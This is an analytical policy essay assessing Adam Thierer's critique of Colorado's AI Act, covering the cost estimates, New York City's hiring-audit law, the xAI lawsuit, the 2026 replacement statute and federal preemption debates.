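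California's rules required firms to send the state abridged assessments every year and to stop processing data if the risks outweighed the benefits, neither of which Colorado required. It is therefore doubtful that the California figures are a lower bound for laws such as Colorado's, as Rinehart considers them. The official hours are still probably the best available guide to the cost for one firm, and they suggest a first-year cost in the tens of thousands of dollars, which is a serious expense for a start-up with five employees but only a nuisance for a company with 200.

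The largest forecasts are for Colorado. In *Unintended Costs*, a study for the Common Sense Institute in Colorado, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) estimated that the act could reduce the state's employment by 30,359 jobs and its GDP by $5.5 billion in 2030. They began with research on venture capital after the EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which found that the number of deals fell by at least 17% and the average amount raised per deal by up to about 40%, compared with the United States. They expected economic growth to bring Colorado $292 million of venture investment in 2026, and a 17% fall would remove about $50 million. They put losses of this kind into an economic model, then tried assuming larger losses.

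| What Young and colleagues assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment 17% lower | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture investment 39.6% lower | 764 | $143 million |
| Tech sector's contribution to growth 40% lower | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Spending on human resources technology 10% higher | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs 1% higher in six sectors | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

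The forecast rises from 764 jobs to 30,359 because Young and colleagues switch to applying the 40% to the growth of the whole tech sector instead of to venture investment. They offer no evidence that venture investment and tech-sector growth would fall together. Even if everything they say about venture capital is right, it supports a forecast of only hundreds of lost jobs.

The study's forecast of 40,000 lost jobs assumes a 1% rise in production costs in six sectors, including health care, finance and insurance. The researchers chose 1% as a conservative figure and did not derive it from the act's duties. The act imposed no further duties on insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms, yet the study attributes nearly 2,600 job losses to extra costs in the insurance sector. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later used the 40,000 figure in an argument about the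 national cost of AI regulation.

The institute calls itself a non-partisan voice for free enterprise. Grantable's *Common Sense Institute*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $4.7 million in grants to the institute between 2020 and 2025, including $1.4 million from the Adolph Coors Foundation. The Colorado Times Recorder (2026) argues that the institute consistently favours policies that benefit its donors. Neither source shows that anyone commissioned this study, and the jump to 30,359 jobs is unconvincing regardless of who funded it.

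Nobody has observed the cost of complying with the Colorado act, because its duties never took effect. Some firms may have spent money preparing for it or invested elsewhere. Kyle Shannon, a Denver start-up founder, wrote in The Colorado Sun in June 2026 that a Colorado Chamber Foundation report linked the law's passage to an exodus of tech companies. He also repeated the figures of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion.

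### Europe as a warning

Europe is Thierer's favourite evidence of what such laws do. In his Virginia testimony, he said that the GDPR and the EU's AI Act had "decimated" European innovation, investment and competition. He pointed out that the United States has 19 of the world's 25 largest digital companies by market value and Europe has two.

The timing doesn't support Thierer's argument that regulation explains Europe's lack of giant technology companies. The EU's AI Act had been in force for less than six months when he testified, and its main duties for high-risk systems had not begun. The GDPR took effect in 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants. Europe also has many languages and less venture capital than the United States, and counting giant companies doesn't separate the effects of these factors from those of regulation.

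The venture capital research that Young and colleagues cite is better evidence, because it compares Europe with the United States before and after the GDPR. They also cite a study finding that the GDPR roughly halved the number of new mobile apps. These findings support Thierer's view that regulation can hurt young firms. But the GDPR governs how almost every business collects and uses personal data, whereas Colorado's act required assessments only for certain decisions and did not stop a firm from training on the data it had. Europe's experience makes some harm to Colorado start-ups plausible but doesn't show how much to expect.

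### Finding problems before anyone is harmed

Defenders of assessments reply that waiting for harm has downsides too, and that applicants bear them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app and got 6 out of 9 for English competency after answering only in German. Proper testing before use could have caught that error. *New Research* also mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An honest description of that software would have exposed the age limits before it rejected anyone. But the government brought that case under existing law, as Thierer would want.

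An assessment helps only if the firm tests thoroughly for discrimination, and Colorado's rules gave firms mixed incentives to do so. Because a firm had to report any discrimination it discovered, a manager worried about the consequences might have preferred not to test. The act's defence for firms that found and fixed their own violations would have reduced this worry but not removed it.

The closest thing to a trial of mandatory assessments is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. For example, if a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The audit is narrower than a Colorado assessment but more demanding,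 because the figures must be calculated and the employer cannot do the audit itself.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own use of a tool meets that test, and outsiders cannot see how its recruiters use the scores.

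In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When they made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. A separate state audit in 2026 looked at the city's own AI and criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

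Thierer can fairly take this as a warning that a mandate may produce only paperwork, or may fail to produce even that. It is weaker support for his alternative, because the department mostly waited for complaints, and relying on complaints has the same drawback under existing discrimination law. Purely voluntary audits would have given the Comptroller even less to check.

Colorado's broader definition of a substantial factor would have made it harder for employers to decide that the law did not apply to them. But the Comptroller was able to find those 17 potential problems because New York employers had to publish their results. In Colorado, outsiders could have read a firm's general website statement, but only the attorney general could have demanded its impact assessment.

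## The delays, the 2026 replacement and Thierer's case for a federal law

New York City started enforcing its hiring law, but Colorado never started enforcing its AI Act, partly because the governor who signed it and the attorney general who had to enforce it both wanted it changed.

### Polis's signing statement

In his May 2024 signing statement, Governor Polis warned that the act would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". He asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would preempt the varied burdens on innovators. Thierer said in an R Street Institute article that month that the statement read more like a veto notice.

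The heading is a slight overstatement. Polis also wrote that the guardrails, the long timeline and the limits in the final version were adequate for him to sign. Thierer quotes that sentence but responds only to the concern in it. Polis was concerned about the impact the law "may have" on the industry, and Thierer turns this into a prediction that such mandates "will result in major costs". The statement is still good evidence for Thierer's side, since a governor has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a bill he is signing.

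### Why legislators could agree only on a delay

Legislators had almost two years to amend the act before it took effect. A state task force reported in January 2025 but offered no concrete solutions, according to the R Street Institute. That May, senators considered a bill to amend the act. Attorney General Phil Weiser testified that the bill was inadequate to address the act's "unintended and problematic consequences" (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). He wanted a one-year delay if legislators could not fix the problems before the session ended. The bill failed, and the February 2026 start date remained.

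Polis called a special session for August. Shortly before it began, the libertarian magazine Reason published *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, in which Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued that a rushed law had left legislators scrambling to fix their own mistakes. R Street's piece on Colorado's "regret" from the same month makes a similar case. It has no byline, so it is safer to read it as the institute's view than as the text of the Reason article.

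The R Street piece argues that Colorado made policy in the wrong order. It says legislators should first let innovators introduce their products, then study any harm, and write rules only if existing laws fall short. It adds that California's privacy agency and New York City had also delayed enforcing narrower rules. Studying the harm first would again depend on knowing which employers use such tools.

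Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that several competing bills failed in the special session before legislators passed a last-minute delay of the act to 30 June 2026. Thierer told Congress a few weeks later that they had voted for the delay because of the act's costs and confusing provisions.

That was probably only part of the reason. Thierer's source for the delay is an Inside AI Policy news report with a headline about a coalition of deployers pursuing "developer liability". If a hiring tool discriminates, the employer and the vendor would each like the other to pay, and clearer definitions would not have settled that dispute.

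Supporters of the act can argue that a workable compromise was available and industry lobbying defeated it. This account and Thierer's could both be true, since firms would lobby hardest over the provisions that cost them most. Weiser, who would have enforced the act, testified that it was problematic, which supports Thierer's account. But the failure of several rival bills does not show that no version could work, and legislators did agree on one in 2026 by giving up the impact assessments.

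### What Thierer asked Congress to do

Thierer presented his remedy to a House Judiciary subcommittee on 18 September 2025. A proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which Polis had supported, had failed that summer. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he said Congress could try again to pass a moratorium or preempt particular kinds of state law.

Under the second option, states could no longer use "AI audits or algorithmic impact assessments" to regulate AI development in the name of preventing discrimination. Only the federal government could impose rules to prevent algorithmic discrimination in advance, and it would apply existing civil rights standards. States could still enforce their general laws after harm occurred. For example, Colorado could act against an employer whose tool unlawfully ranked applicants over 50 too low, but could not require the employer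 to write an impact assessment beforehand.

Thierer also wanted Congress to preempt state rules for the most advanced models and leave their safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI centre. He proposed a standing working group to agree on common definitions of terms such as "high risk". He was open to new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

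Thierer says Congress should oversee the development of AI, while states can police its use. Colorado's impact assessment does not fit this division well. Employers had to write it, and it covered their own purpose, data and safeguards, which are all matters of use. Thierer's plan would still stop states from requiring the assessment because it comes before any harm, so he needs to defend a distinction between rules that apply before harm and rules that apply after it. He also leaves it unclear whether a state could still require a notice to applicants, which comes before any harm but is not an audit.

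Thierer argues for federal control because AI markets cross state lines. If a few large states set strict rules, he says, firms everywhere will have to follow them, and other states will lose the chance to try lighter rules. This is persuasive for a general-purpose model that a company sells in the same form across the country, but much less so for an employer, which can follow Colorado's rules when filling jobs in Denver and another state's rules elsewhere. The vendor of a hiring tool is somewhere in between.

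Thierer points out that Congress has preempted state law before, in aviation, railways and medical devices. The medical device law he quotes bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, so companies must still meet a federal standard. For unintended bias in hiring, that standard would be Title VII, and Trump had told agencies five months earlier to give such cases low priority. A state's own discrimination law would remain in force under Thierer's plan, but someone would still have to discover the bias.

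### The executive order and the xAI lawsuit

In December 2025, before Congress acted, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws. Colorado's law was the only one the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to a new litigation task force at the Justice Department.

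The AI company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, claiming that the act violated the Constitution, and asked for a preliminary injunction. About two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. The department alleged that the act denied people equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact by race or sex but exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

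The department's complaint about diversity concerned an exemption that legislators could have deleted. Its complaint about disparate impact went further than Thierer, who thought a new rule was unnecessary, by arguing that the Constitution forbids one. An argument that broad might also threaten older disparate-impact laws, including some that Thierer relies on when he says existing law is enough.

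Thierer's language about the act had sharpened by then. In late 2025, he and Frazier wrote in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that Colorado's act would expand "disparate impact theories" and in effect add "a DEI oversight layer" to all algorithmic systems. They overstated the act's scope, since almost all its duties covered only high-risk systems. They also cited the forecast of 30,000 lost jobs as an "independent analysis" without mentioning how much it depended on an assumed slump across the whole tech sector.

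On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports. The judge did not rule on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The order therefore supports neither Thierer's criticisms nor the Justice Department's.

### What the replacement law kept and dropped

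Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, less than three weeks after the order. Rodriguez, Titone and Rutinel, who had all promoted the original law, are among the sponsors of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision.

| Colorado AI Act | 2026 replacement law | Objection of Thierer's that the change meets |
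|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Dropped; existing discrimination law applies | Vague new discrimination rule |
| Impact assessment, annual review, risk management programme | Dropped | Costly paperwork before any harm |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Dropped | Reporting burden |
| Developer's documentation for the deployer | Kept, but need not describe tests for bias | Paperwork, in part |
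| Notice before the decision | Kept; a prominent posting or link is enough | Paperwork, in part |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Kept; due within 30 days, with some details only on request | Paperwork, in part |
| Correction of data, and human review | Kept; review only where "commercially reasonable" | Little change |
| "Substantial factor" test | "Materially influence" test | Vague terms, in part |
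| Defence for firms that fixed their own violations | 60 days to fix most violations after a notice, until 2030 | Fear of liability |

Thierer's main objections therefore prevailed, whether or not he influenced the outcome. The replacement also addresses his complaint about importing European regulation. It omits the 2024 act's duty of care, risk programmes and assessments, which Priebe and Riley (2026) trace to the EU's AI Act in *Colorado's AI Reset*. Thierer does not appear to have commented publicly on the lawsuit or the replacement.

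Under the new law, the Denver employer with the ranking tool can give notice through a link in its job advertisement. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask which product the employer used and where her data came from, correct factual errors, and request a review by someone with the authority to overrule the decision. She cannot demand a correction of the score.

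The 2026 replacement removes any duty to find out whether the tool ranks older applicants too low. The applicant will know that software scored her, which may give her a reason to complain, but the law doesn't require that she or the employer ever see how it scored everyone else.

If she sues for discrimination under Colorado law, the replacement divides liability between the employer and the vendor according to their shares of the fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. This addresses the liability question that divided businesses in 2025. A developer is not liable under this provision for a use it neither intended nor marketed, which addresses much of the worry behind the library analogy.

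Small firms lost their exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the new law applies to organisations of any size, and to nonprofits. The loss matters less because the new law requires none of the tasks small firms were exempt from, and the old act already required them to provide notices and appeals.

Colorado dropped most of the rules Thierer disliked, but it has not set aside much money for enforcement. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Thierer had advised seeing which agencies needed more resources before writing new rules.

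### Unfinished rules and an unfinished lawsuit

The new test is still vague in places. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The old act probably did not cover the program that discards applications without a CV, because that is a narrow procedural task. The replacement excludes such tasks only if they do not materially influence the decision, and discarding an application clearly affects the outcome. The replacement may therefore cover this simple program, even though it is the narrower law.

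By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and reviews, and he may also clarify what "materially influence" means. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office proposed rules on 11 August 2026, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections, including one to a presumption that a tool influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker looked at its output and reached a matching result. A recruiter who sees an applicant's low score and rejects him would trigger the presumption even if she would have rejected him anyway, though the employer could rebut it by showing that she had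 independently reviewed his application. Crenshaw rightly says this confuses correlation with causation, but the employer holds nearly all the evidence of how the recruiter decided, so the state would struggle to prove influence without some presumption.

Crenshaw also asks the attorney general to confirm that the law doesn't cover simple "if-then" cut-offs, which would settle the missing-CV case. The Chamber also objects that the draft would make employers name each source of an applicant's data, including individual data brokers. It thinks naming categories of sources should be enough.

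Crenshaw's complaint about costs is much like Thierer's in Virginia, since the department has published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost. The Chamber wants firms to have at least twelve months after the final rules before they must comply. The department has offered only a nonbinding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general appears not to have adopted final rules by early December.

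The lawsuit has also continued despite the repeal of the law it challenged. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that xAI has 28 days from the repeal of the old act to amend its complaint and challenge the new one. Under the signed text, the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, so if the 28 days run from then, xAI has until late January. The old duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026, which left a gap before the repeal in which the court's order kept the state from enforcing them. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the case as continuing in October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the case could still delay the new law.

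Arnold & Porter reported that by July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, was objecting that the replacement had not narrowed Colorado's law enough.

### The patchwork and Congress

Thierer told the House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, but firms do not have to comply with bills that have not become law. Among enacted laws, the Colorado model has not spread as he feared in 2024. Virginia's governor vetoed the state's version, Texas dropped liability for unintended effects, and Colorado abandoned the central duties of its own act. Thierer could reply that states retreated because of critics' warnings and federal threats, which may well be true of Colorado.

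A real patchwork remains, and part of it begins on 1 January 2027, when California's rules on automated decisions take effect alongside Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan calls the decisions they cover "a tangled web of overlaps". California's rules apply only if a tool substantially replaces human judgment, whereas Colorado's apply if it materially influences the result. Suppose a company hires in both states, and its recruiter understands the tool's rankings, checks them against other information and can overrule them. The company would probably be subject to Colorado's law but not California's rules. If it instead let the tool reject applicants automatically, it would have to give them a fuller notice in California than in Colorado.

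This means extra legal work for the company, though it can meet both sets of rules at once. The situation is similar for the most advanced models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on them, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws that share a structure can still differ in details that are expensive to comply with, which supports Thierer's case for common definitions. The shared structure fits less well with his warning that a "regulatory cacophony" of conflicting policies would chill competition and investment nationwide.

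Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. In June, the White House was reportedly considering a deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption. Thierer strongly supports preemption, but he and Josh Withrow rejected this deal in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in place while adding federal restrictions on speech.

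The November elections may have made his version harder to pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports an appetite among members of the new Congress for heavy-handed AI regulation. Any such bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, and Londono hopes this will push the two sides towards a modest federal law.
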